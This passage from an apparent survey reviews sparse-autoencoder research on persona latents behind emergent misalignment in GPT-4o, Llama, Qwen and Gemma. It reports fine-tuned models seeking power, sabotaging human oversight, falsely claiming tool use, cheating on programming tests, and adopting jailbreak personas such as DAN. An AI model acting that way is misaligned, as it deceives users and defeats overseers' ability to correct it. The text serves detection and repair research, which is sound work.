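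Trained SAEs clearly outperform controls on some harder tests. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a chess-playing model could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on the same network with random weights. In GPT-2, an SAE with a fixed random decoder was much worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit by changing a few latents. The results of Korznikov and colleagues don't count against superposition, because they concern SAE scores, not how the model stores its features. Given these results, a useful control for persona work is to repeat a steering experiment with the best-looking latent from a restricted SAE, such as one with a fixed random decoder.

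### When the label doesn't predict the effect

After labelling a latent from the texts that activate it most, researchers usually check the label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this check is too narrow. They tried a range of positive and negative strengths, steered with several latents at once, and compared the results with those from random directions that disturbed the activations about as much.

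The clearest case is a latent in Gemma 2 2B whose top texts were mostly disclaimers about being an AI. Steering against it with a vector about a quarter as long as a typical activation reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, as the label would suggest. But all 36 answers also took on a collective "we" voice, which the label gave no reason to expect. Only 6% of answers had used that voice before steering, and the steered text was as varied as usual.

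A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B produced musings about contemplation instead of disclaimers, but this case is much weaker because only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition. A standard detector for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the 96, so studies that rely on such detectors may be counting broken text as a successful change of style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents and found no other such switches. They don't conclude that switches are rare, because Qwen's text tended to break down before its style could change cleanly.

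Steering with several latents had effects that steering with single latents didn't. One test used three Qwen latents labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced answers with the layout of a recipe and meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions and none of 360 for other sets of three latents. The three latents seem to share a function that none of their labels describes. In a Llama model, though, suppressing one latent hard enough did about as much damage as suppressing three, so some of the effect may come from the strength of the suppression.

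A test that Shi and colleagues describe also suggests that top texts are a poor guide to effects. Researchers grouped latents with similar top texts and asked a language model which one in each group would steer a given prompt. Using the top texts alone, the model scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It improved to 0.381 when given information about which later latents each candidate affected. The researchers made the task hard on purpose by choosing similar candidates, but someone choosing among a dozen villain latents faces much the same problem.

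### Why personas are a hard case

Most of these tests used first letters, cities or artificial data. Nobody has measured how often the same failures affect persona latents, but there are reasons to expect them to be common.

A persona lasts for a whole conversation, while an SAE processes one token at a time. Throughout a villain's speech, the villain feature is active alongside narrower ones, such as gloating or making threats. If one of these is active only when a villain is speaking, its latent can absorb the villain feature, just as the "short" latent absorbed "starts with S". The general villain latent would then switch on and off during the speech even though the character hadn't changed.

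Character traits are also correlated, which is the condition for hedging. Testing whether a latent blends cruelty with deceit would require characters with only one of the traits, such as a cruel but honest judge. A latent that stands for cruelty alone should be as active on the judge as on a cruel liar.

Finally, a model may need more than one dimension to represent a persona. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs of five designs represented years in Llama 3.1 8B with many latents, some for a decade and some for the last digit. If villains vary in how menacing and how theatrical they are, an SAE might have one latent for cold, quiet villains and another for ranting ones. Steering with either would produce only one sort of villain, and neither would be the model's whole representation of villainy.

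### Better designs and more modest aims

One response is to improve the SAE. The Matryoshka design greatly reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues show in *Feature Hedging* that its smallest groups of latents act like very narrow SAEs and therefore hedge more. Changing how much each group counts in the loss balances the two problems better but eliminates neither. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a design that learns feature hierarchies, but it measures absorption with the same first-letter task, so the earlier doubt about characters applies here too. TopK's advantage on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where partly random TopK SAEs again scored close to trained ones.

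Another response is to treat the dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, without claiming that it lists the features the model really uses. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. On this view, researchers can use latents to form hypotheses and then test them in later experiments.

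In one experiment from the survey by Shi and colleagues, a classifier had learned to judge people's professions by their gender, because gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. A person reviewed the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24%. Nobody had to show that the latents were true features, because accuracy on the test data showed whether removing them helped.

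The same approach can work for personas if researchers try several steering strengths, compare the results with random directions, and check for changes the label doesn't cover. It is much less useful for ruling a persona out, because absorption can prevent a villain latent from activating while the model is playing a villain.

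## Finding persona features in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues had shown from a model's answers that training on insecure code can make it malicious in general. To find what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, used an SAE to break the difference into latents, and steered with the latents that had increased most. Steering toward one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, could make the original model malicious, and steering away from it could make the retrained models behave better.

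### Training models to go wrong

The team needed several misaligned models to compare. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance, and give each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. For a question about nosebleeds after using a sauna, the obviously wrong answer was to spend more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one was to take a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand, which sounds medical but would make bleeding worse. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure and insecure code.

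Every copy trained on wrong answers or insecure code became broadly misaligned, and none of the copies trained on correct answers did. The misalignment rate was around 60% for wrong advice and around 20% for insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. They got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the fine-tuning can't simply be undoing that training.

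They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the grader rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so most of the malicious character must have come from the model itself, which suggests that the model already had some representation of such a character.

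o3-mini writes out its reasoning before answering, so the team could read that too. After training, the reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now", from a well-known jailbreak). No version of the model did this in more than about 8% of cases, but these mentions are evidence for personas without relying on an SAE.

### From two million latents to ten

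The SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (the model before post-training), using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They used the base model because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. The passages were 1,024 tokens long, which gives a character more room to develop than the 64-token passages in OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-4.

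The procedure is a form of model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test questions and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except those in the system prompt.
2. They subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over nine misaligned models (eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code). They ranked the latents by their increase and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
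3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and then tuned the strength for each of these within the 10% limit on incoherent answers.
4. They selected the ten latents with the strongest effect, checked that steering the misaligned models away from them reduced misalignment, and worked out what each one might represent.

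None of the nine latents that rose more than latent #10 was among the final ten. A large increase is therefore weak evidence that a latent drives the behaviour, and the selection depends mostly on the steering test.

The selection can also exaggerate small effects. If someone tests 1,000 latents and keeps the ten with the highest misalignment rates, some of those rates will be high partly by chance. This matters little for #10, which reached 57%, but more for the last five, which reached only 6–9%.

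### The toxic persona latent

The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the test questions. When the team steered it with #10 and prompted it for one wish, it produced a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Wang and colleagues compare the steered answers to those of a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's summary, this worked almost completely for the model trained on insecure code but less well for the one trained on bad legal advice. Other changes must therefore contribute to the legal-advice model's misalignment.

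In ordinary text, the latent is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd, a Harry Potter fan-fiction character scheming to force Harry into marriage, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. These passages have different topics and few words in common, but they share a type of speaker, which supports reading the latent as a persona. Its highest activations also often fall on unremarkable words, as expected if the latent tracks who is speaking.

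In chats, jailbreaks activate the latent strongly, especially those that ask the model to play a character. The researchers collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had o3-mini pick out the prompts that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. The latent's peak activation is higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time. It is higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind, such as a request for harmful advice presented as historical research, 93% of the time. Length may explain some of this, because a detailed character description makes a prompt longer, which gives the latent more chances to reach a high peak.

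The tokens that best match the latent's decoder direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". These tokens fit the airmen better than the marriage plot, so the latent may represent violent hostility more than a whole character. Wang and colleagues prefer the persona reading because distinct characters keep appearing in the texts that activate the latent.

### Six latents related to sarcasm

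Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm in some way, and the remaining three to fiction or first-person narration. Of the three sarcasm latents with the strongest effects, #89 is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, #31 on reports of other people's sarcastic remarks, and #55 on sarcastic lines spoken by fictional characters. In chats, all three are most active when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic.

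Training on bad advice would plausibly strengthen these latents. Satire is one kind of ordinary text in which writers confidently recommend terrible things, so a model that has to predict bad advice can use what it learned from satire.

Some of the latents have overlapping directions. The cosine similarity is 0.33 between #31 and #55, but only 0.02 between #10 and #55. Latent #89 ("sarcastic advice") has a similarity of 0.34 with #340, which is active on sarcastic descriptions of what not to do, and 0.20 with #10, the toxic persona. Adding 0.4 along #89 therefore raises the projection onto #340 by about 0.14, so an experiment that steers with #89 also steers slightly with #340 and, to a lesser extent, with #10.

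Wang and colleagues say that the sarcasm latents are much more similar to each other than random latents are, but are not equivalent. Their results can't show whether GPT-4o has several kinds of sarcasm feature or one that the SAE has split.

### Different latents, different misbehaviour

A single misalignment rate hides differences in the models' behaviour, so the researchers used a larger set of 179 prompts to test for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each kind. The first four columns of results are for the original GPT-4o steered with one latent, and the last two are for fine-tuned models without steering.

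| Behaviour | Toxic persona (#10) | Sarcastic advice (#89) | Sarcasm and satire (#31) | Sarcasm in fiction (#55) | Trained on subtly wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 60 | 20 |
| Power-seeking | 68 | 63 | 78 | 70 | 71 | 33 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 76 | 43 | 78 | 84 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 57 | 59 | 69 | 92 | 22 |
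| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 83 | 12 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 18 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 2 |

The toxic persona latent (#10) causes the most misalignment overall but no factual errors, whereas the health model gets facts wrong in 83% of its answers. So #10 can account for much of the malice that spreads to other topics, but not for the wrong answers the model learned to give. A malicious character would presumably also lie about facts at least sometimes, so the latent seems to cover only part of how such a character behaves.

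Steering with latent #55 makes 59% of answers satirical or absurd. It also makes more than two-thirds of answers harmful on the tests for illegal advice and vulnerable users. Steering with #269, the latent for scathing reviews, causes only 6% overall misalignment but makes the model rank résumés incorrectly 77% of the time, a side effect that a researcher who looked only at the overall rate would miss.

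No single latent's profile matches any fine-tuned model's profile. A combination of latents might match one, but each published profile covers only one latent.

The latents predict some differences between the fine-tuned models. Training on obviously wrong advice activates #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice activates #249, a latent for understatement. The models trained on obviously wrong advice also give more satirical answers, up to 14% compared with at most 3%, as one would expect from the effect of #55. Wang and colleagues call this comparison suggestive because it used only one training run for each dataset.

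### Why fine-tuning would activate a persona

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers about car maintenance can make it act like a villain, even though the answers contain no instructions to do so. Wang and colleagues' explanation matches the persona account. They argue that a malicious character learned in pre-training makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour.

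To test part of this, they steered GPT-4o with latent #10 before any fine-tuning and measured its loss on the answers in each dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning works by lowering this loss, and strengthening the latent is a direct way to lower it when the answers are wrong.

The change in loss could help developers check data before they train on it. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, it distinguished datasets of wrong advice from datasets of correct advice with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For individual prompts, the area was 0.82. Other latents might lower the loss more than latent #10 does, so the experiment doesn't show that activating #10 is the easiest way for training to lower it.

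### Latents as an early warning

Developers could use a latent as a warning if its activation rises before a model visibly misbehaves. Among the models trained on synthetic advice and code, the increase in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one. This isn't an independent test for the models trained on obviously wrong advice or insecure code, because Wang and colleagues used those same models to rank the latents. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test because they weren't used in the ranking, although they were trained on the same questions.

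One experiment mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment became noticeable when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. But latent #10's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment rate was still about zero. The latent can therefore be used to detect bad training data that the test questions miss, though this result doesn't show that the model trained on 5% wrong answers would do anything harmful.

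In another case, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that cheat on programming tests, for instance by skipping them. The model's misalignment rate on the 44 questions was 0%, but latent #10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest solutions, and the model did misbehave on other tests. It sabotaged human oversight in 46% of scenarios, compared with 23% for the control, and pretended to have used tools it didn't have in 18%, compared with 7%.

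Latent #10 accounted for only part of the cheating model's behaviour. Steering the original GPT-4o with it increased sabotage of oversight but not false claims about tools. When the researchers repeated the diffing procedure on the cheating model, they found other latents, including one for deception that strongly increased those false claims. An alarm based only on the toxic persona latent could therefore miss a model that mainly deceives people.

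Models trained on human-written answers are harder to interpret. Some had a high misalignment rate, but latent #10 was not very active in them. Their misalignment came with a lot of incoherence, and it appeared whether the training answers were good or bad. A model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested that a user with a trespassing neighbour should urinate on his own lawn every morning to "assert dominance". Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, which seems right. Even so, a latent chosen for one kind of misalignment can have low activation in a model that a behavioural test would flag as misaligned.

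Latent #10 may also show when a repair is incomplete, though the evidence is a single comparison. Training the insecure-code model on just over a hundred examples of secure code reduced its misalignment rate from 17.7% to about 0.1%. Training it on about the same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the latent's activation stayed above its original level. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

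All these tests used a latent chosen because it caused a known problem. Wang and colleagues also ranked latents without the test questions, using only 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The most relevant latents still ranked high among the 2.1 million, with the three main sarcasm latents at 45th, 47th and 73rd and the toxic persona latent at 58th.

So a person who didn't know the models were misaligned would still have found a toxic character and three kinds of sarcasm by reading descriptions of the top 100 latents. But they would have had to recognise these four as more worrying than the other 96. To confirm the suspicion by steering, they would also need a test for the harmful behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show how to find one.

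### The assistant persona latent

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, uses the same SAE but tests the 1,000 latents at the other end of the ranking, whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Several of the ten that best restored good behaviour are active on advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

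The latent with the largest fall, #−1, seems to represent the model's default assistant character. In web text, it is most active on instructions and consumer advice. In chats, its activation peaks at the end of the marker that opens each assistant reply, where it is the most active latent in the SAE. It is also more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers in the role of the user. Steering towards #−1 produces clear, neutral, practical advice, and steering away from it produces abstract and whimsical answers.

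When the researchers steered the misaligned models towards #−1, the misalignment and incoherence rates both fell below 1% in every model, well under the 10% incoherence that the original study allowed. All the other latents that restored good behaviour made the answers less coherent. The two rates don't measure whether the models also went back to giving correct advice about health or cars, because a polite and coherent answer can still be wrong.

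Raising #−1 makes a misaligned model behave well, but lowering it in the original model causes little misalignment. The same is true of many other latents whose activation fell. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, causes misalignment when raised and reduces it when lowered. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it.

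One possible explanation is that weakening the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. Most of the possible replacements are harmless, as the whimsical answers suggest. Strengthening a character does specify the replacement, whether that is a villain or the assistant, which can displace the villain. On this view, training on bad advice weakens the assistant and supplies a malicious replacement.

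A more mundane explanation is that several latents contribute to the assistant, so lowering one leaves enough of the others to keep the model well behaved. Lowering several at once would help distinguish the two explanations. Testing latents together matters because suppressing three of them in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's recipe experiment did damage that suppressing any one did not. If lowering all the assistant latents made the model malicious, the asymmetry would be a result of testing them one at a time.

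### Choosing latents by attribution

The diffing procedure steers only with latents whose activations changed a lot, so it can miss one that rose slightly but has a large effect. It also needs a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems by estimating how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

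Ideally, they would reset each latent's direction to an average level and measure how much less likely the answer became. This would require a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive for two million of them. They use a gradient instead. Write a for the activation at one token of the prompt, ā for the average activation over many prompts, and d for the latent's decoder direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the answer, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. Resetting the direction moves the activation by (ā − a) · d along d, so the loss increases by approximately

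δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

This is the latent's attribution, which they average over the prompt's tokens. It is large when the direction is more active than usual and extra activity makes the answer more likely.

Suppose one latent has an activation of 5, an average activation of 1, and a g · d of −0.01. Its attribution is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. A second latent has an activation of 1.5, an average of 1, and a g · d of −0.4, so its attribution is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Ranking by activation alone would put the first latent higher, even though the second's estimated contribution is five times as large.

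Some latents make any fluent answer more likely, which says nothing about misbehaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt from the same model and subtract the attributions. The activations on the prompt are identical in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

δ(bad) − δ(good) = −((g_bad − g_good) · d)((a − ā) · d)

If a latent makes both answers equally more likely, the difference between the two gradients along d is zero. A latent that makes the bad answer more likely relative to the other gets a positive score if it is more active than usual.

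The estimate relies on the gradient staying roughly constant between the current reading and the average, which may not hold for large changes. The reading is also the dot product of the whole activation with the decoder direction, computed without the SAE's encoder. Because directions overlap, part of it can come from other features, so a latent can have a nonzero attribution even when it is inactive in the SAE. For these reasons the researchers use attribution only to choose candidates, which they then test by steering.

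In the first test, they used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice. More of the 100 latents with the highest attribution could change misalignment than of the 100 with the largest activation differences, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a test using 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They also compared the effects with those of random latents, which makes it less likely that just any push of this size would have worked as well.

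The same candidate latent had the largest effect in both tests. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable agreement by 40. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the tokens that match its direction include "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

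This complicates the persona explanation, because many different characters can have a provocative tone. The latent might be part of a malicious persona, or it might weaken the model's restraint in general, so that it insults one user and flatters another. Steering alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could learn more by testing whether the provocative latent still causes misalignment when they hold the toxic persona latent at its normal level.

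### From causal handle to feature

Of the six levels of claim about features, causal use is the one best supported for the persona latents. Raising latent #10 causes misalignment, lowering it reduces misalignment, and the loss experiment gives a reason why fine-tuning would activate it. This is enough to call it a causal handle, meaning something researchers can adjust to change behaviour. The evidence is weaker for the full path from bad data to misaligned behaviour, and Wang and colleagues say that tracing it may require studying the model's circuits.

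Identifying what latent #10 represents is harder, because a blend of hostility, crude language and a desire for control could pass the same steering tests. Training a second SAE from different random weights would show whether #10 reappears. Testing the latent on characters with only some of these traits, such as a polite poisoner, would help show whether it is a blend.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later applied the diffing procedure to open-weight models. Its final selection favoured latents whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, toxic content or sarcasm, so the method built in some resemblance to the GPT-4o latents.

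Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and it appeared often enough to measure without a huge number of samples. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the malicious character was likely to be among the largest changes. The type of fine-tuning may matter too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that it affected whether training used a persona direction at all in Qwen2.5-32B. A developer's normal post-training would change many latents for harmless reasons, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to find even fewer of the latents that cause a problem there.

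## Persona features in open-weight models and where they come from

Only OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's internals, so other researchers have to test OpenAI's findings on models whose weights anyone can download. Two groups have done this with four models between them. Both found latents for villains, jailbreaks and sarcasm that could make a well-behaved model malicious.

### Villains in Llama and Qwen

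In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, small chat models from Meta and Alibaba. They did the work during a fellowship at Anthropic and stopped when they learned of a similar study by OpenAI, so the results are preliminary.

Each SAE has 131,072 latents, about a sixteenth as many as OpenAI's. Arditi and Chen expected the relevant features to belong to the assistant character, so unlike OpenAI, they trained their SAEs on the chat models themselves and used chat for about 30% of the training text. When they compared SAEs trained on different mixtures, the one trained only on pre-training text yielded noticeably fewer latents related to misalignment. They aren't confident in this result, and OpenAI found the toxic persona latent without any chat data. OpenAI's much larger SAE may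 have made up for the missing chats.

They also ranked latents differently from OpenAI. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, then averaged its activations at the last token before each reply over a set of medical questions. Subtracting the original model's average gives a vector for what training changed. They kept the 200 latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to this vector.

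The best match among the ten selected Llama latents had a cosine similarity of 0.134. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically score about 0.016, so this is well above chance, but it is still a small part of the change. If the ten latents were all at right angles to one another, together they would account for only about 11% of the vector's squared length.

Arditi and Chen chose those ten by having Claude describe each latent and rate its relevance to misalignment, and by steering the model while it answered 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. One Llama latent is active on "DAN" jailbreaks that ask for an evil character. When they steered with it and asked the model for its one wish, it answered with a plan to cause a nuclear meltdown. Another is active on descriptions of gaslighting and abusive relationships, and steering with it made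 the model describe ruling the world by isolating anyone who disobeyed. Steering with a third Llama latent, for nonsense, produced advice on making money quickly that began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. Qwen has a latent for fictional villains such as Sauron, and one for cruelty.

Setting the ten latents to zero in one layer significantly reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models and kept their answers coherent. Some misalignment remained, so other changes must contribute.

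Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model three times and found that 145 of Llama's top 200 latents appeared in every run, including all ten. For Qwen, 158 did, including five of its ten. This suggests the selection is fairly stable across fine-tuning runs, but they used the same SAE each time, and a retrained SAE might have divided the activations differently.

They were more puzzled to find that the Llama latents also rose, though less, after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice. They tentatively guess that chat training suppresses these latents and that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. A small rise in the latents is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning data was bad.

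### Four models and three kinds of bad advice

To avoid this problem, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with each other in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. For each kind of advice (medical, legal and security), they fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on good ones. Changes that come from training on any medical text, for example, should then cancel out. They reused Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and added Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, for which Google had released SAEs.

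Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35%. After fine-tuning on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer out of 240. Most of the 200 latents that rose furthest in each comparison had no obvious connection to misalignment and tracked things like the structure of a conversation. But in every model, some latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while some for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

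The team picked about 30 latents per model by reading their descriptions, then used each one to steer the well-behaved copies. They capped incoherent answers at 10%, as OpenAI did.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 36% | 28% |
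| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Overall, 20% of the chosen latents worked, and some of these only barely. The weakest reached 4.4%.

The 62% comes from Gemma 3's latent #16410, which is active on requests to become an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it makes the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they are hypothetical. Vetter and colleagues compare it to GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. However, the disclaimers suggest that the model is playing a requested role, and the latent may represent the request for a harmful persona as much as the persona itself.

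Some of the other successful latents are even less like characters. Three in Gemma 2 each reached more than 30%, but one made the model declare godlike power, another made it moralise about gender roles, and the third made it call for collective action. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds similar variety among fine-tuned models, which can have equal rates on the standard eight questions but misbehave in quite different ways.

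### Would any latent have done?

Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering strongly enough in any direction would make a model behave badly. They steered each of three models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200, and recorded the highest misalignment rate each latent reached within the incoherence limit. These rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones.

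This is a good control because both groups of latents had shifted a lot in training and differed mainly in their descriptions. The descriptions must therefore carry real information about what a latent does, which earlier results on labels gave reason to doubt. The control doesn't show that the successful latents represent characters, since the random ones were mostly about unrelated things. A stricter comparison would use latents for unpleasant subjects, such as war crimes or fraud, that don't involve adopting a voice. The control also left out Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

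### Two complications

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation in any model between how high a latent ranked by its rise during fine-tuning and how large an effect it had, though one might expect a correlation if fine-tuning works by turning up a persona. This agrees with the GPT-4o results. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three kinds of advice and induced 10% misalignment, while its latent for godlike declarations ranked 174th, 74th and 330th and induced 36%. In Gemma 3, latent #16410 never ranked higher than 87th. The candidates all came from the top of the ranking, so we don't know whether latents that hardly moved would have had as much effect.

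The latent that induces the most misalignment is not always the best one to turn down in a misaligned model. In Gemma 3, turning down the strongest inducer, #16410, cut the misalignment rate from 35% to 5% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. A latent active on science fiction about AI taking over had induced only 4% misalignment, yet turning it down lowered the same two models' rates to 4% and 9%. In the Qwen model trained on legal advice, turning down the strongest inducer, a latent for the view that the end justifies the means, cut the rate only from 21% to 18%, while turning down a latent for sarcastic praise cut it to 5%.

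One exception to this pattern is Gemma 2's latent for godlike declarations. Steering it worked in both directions, and turning it down left under 1% misalignment in every case. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works when a latent matches whatever causes that particular model's misbehaviour. This is plausible, but so far they have inferred the match from whether suppression worked.

Turning up latents whose activation had fallen during training also worked. Turning up one for the assistant's role lowered the rate for Llama's medical model from 23% to 1.7%, and the assistant latent in GPT-4o had a similar effect. Neither approach made the models' answers more coherent, and the models trained on security advice were the hardest to repair.

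These differences between domains fit a more sceptical account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between fine-tuned models. They could also predict how evil the answers to a question would be from its distance to the training data in the original model's activations, with closer questions drawing more evil answers (average rank correlation −0.73). They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. If a villain had replaced the assistant outright, its behaviour shouldn't depend so much on the subject, but a persona that some subjects bring out more than others could still produce this pattern.

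### Tracing latents to web pages

If pre-training formed these latents, text similar to the pre-training data should still activate them. The four models' training data isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from an open training corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked the pages by average activation for each of 23 latents that had induced misalignment.

The top pages for #16410 were mostly about dark fictional characters. Those for other latents included accounts of domination and abuse, some written in the first person by victims, and vigilante stories that present harm as self-defence. The top pages for the sarcasm latents covered all sorts of subjects but shared a mocking tone. Many of the pages were blogs, opinion pieces and fan wikis, and some weren't harmful. The ranking shows what kind of text activates a latent, but only removing such text before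 pre-training could show that it formed the latent.

The team then trained models on the pages. Training on the raw pages raised 21 of the 23 targeted latents, as expected. For a fairer test of behaviour, they took pages for three of the latents, had a language model write a question that each page could answer, and had another model remove web clutter while keeping the original content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs didn't produce clean misalignment in any model. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

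They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using each page only as inspiration. Training on 1,000 of these pairs gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with 9.6% incoherence. The pairs also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% when trained on pairs derived from a Gemma 3 latent, more than with pairs derived from its own.

Subject matter explains part of this. Synthetic pairs based on random pages produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the chosen pages at the same training settings. Across the four matched comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the chosen pages. Each comparison used one training run per dataset and the same eight questions, so the exact figure could easily change.

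The human text may have failed because of its format. A blog post is an odd reply to a user, and models trained on raw pages often produced something like a web page instead of an answer. OpenAI saw a similar mixture of misalignment and incoherence when it trained GPT-4o on human-written answers. The reason could also be that phrasing typical of language models matters in itself. Vetter and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, and say that human-written answers in a proper question-and-answer format would help. They also suggest, in line with the persona account, that the model already has the villain persona from pre-training and that the synthetic pairs attach it to the assistant's role.

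### Role-play and storytelling

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives this interpretation some support from a smaller model in the same family, Gemma 3 4B. It compared the model's latents when it answered as the default assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. The comparison focused mainly on the tokens between the user's message and the reply, in three layers.

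After filtering, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 latents with the played characters in the three layers, and 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Steering with a few early latents could also interrupt a character, so that the model began to explain how it would play the dog instead of playing it. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a played character is built on top of the assistant, while a character in a story isn't.

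If so, a page about a villain might strengthen the villain as something to write about without changing the assistant. But the comparison is somewhat uneven because the assistant and the characters answered many of the same messages, while the stories came from different prompts. Some of the shared latents may only reflect the shared text. *Story Imprinting* also reports contrary evidence, since the traits of characters in third-person stories did pass to the assistant.

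### Ordinary personality traits

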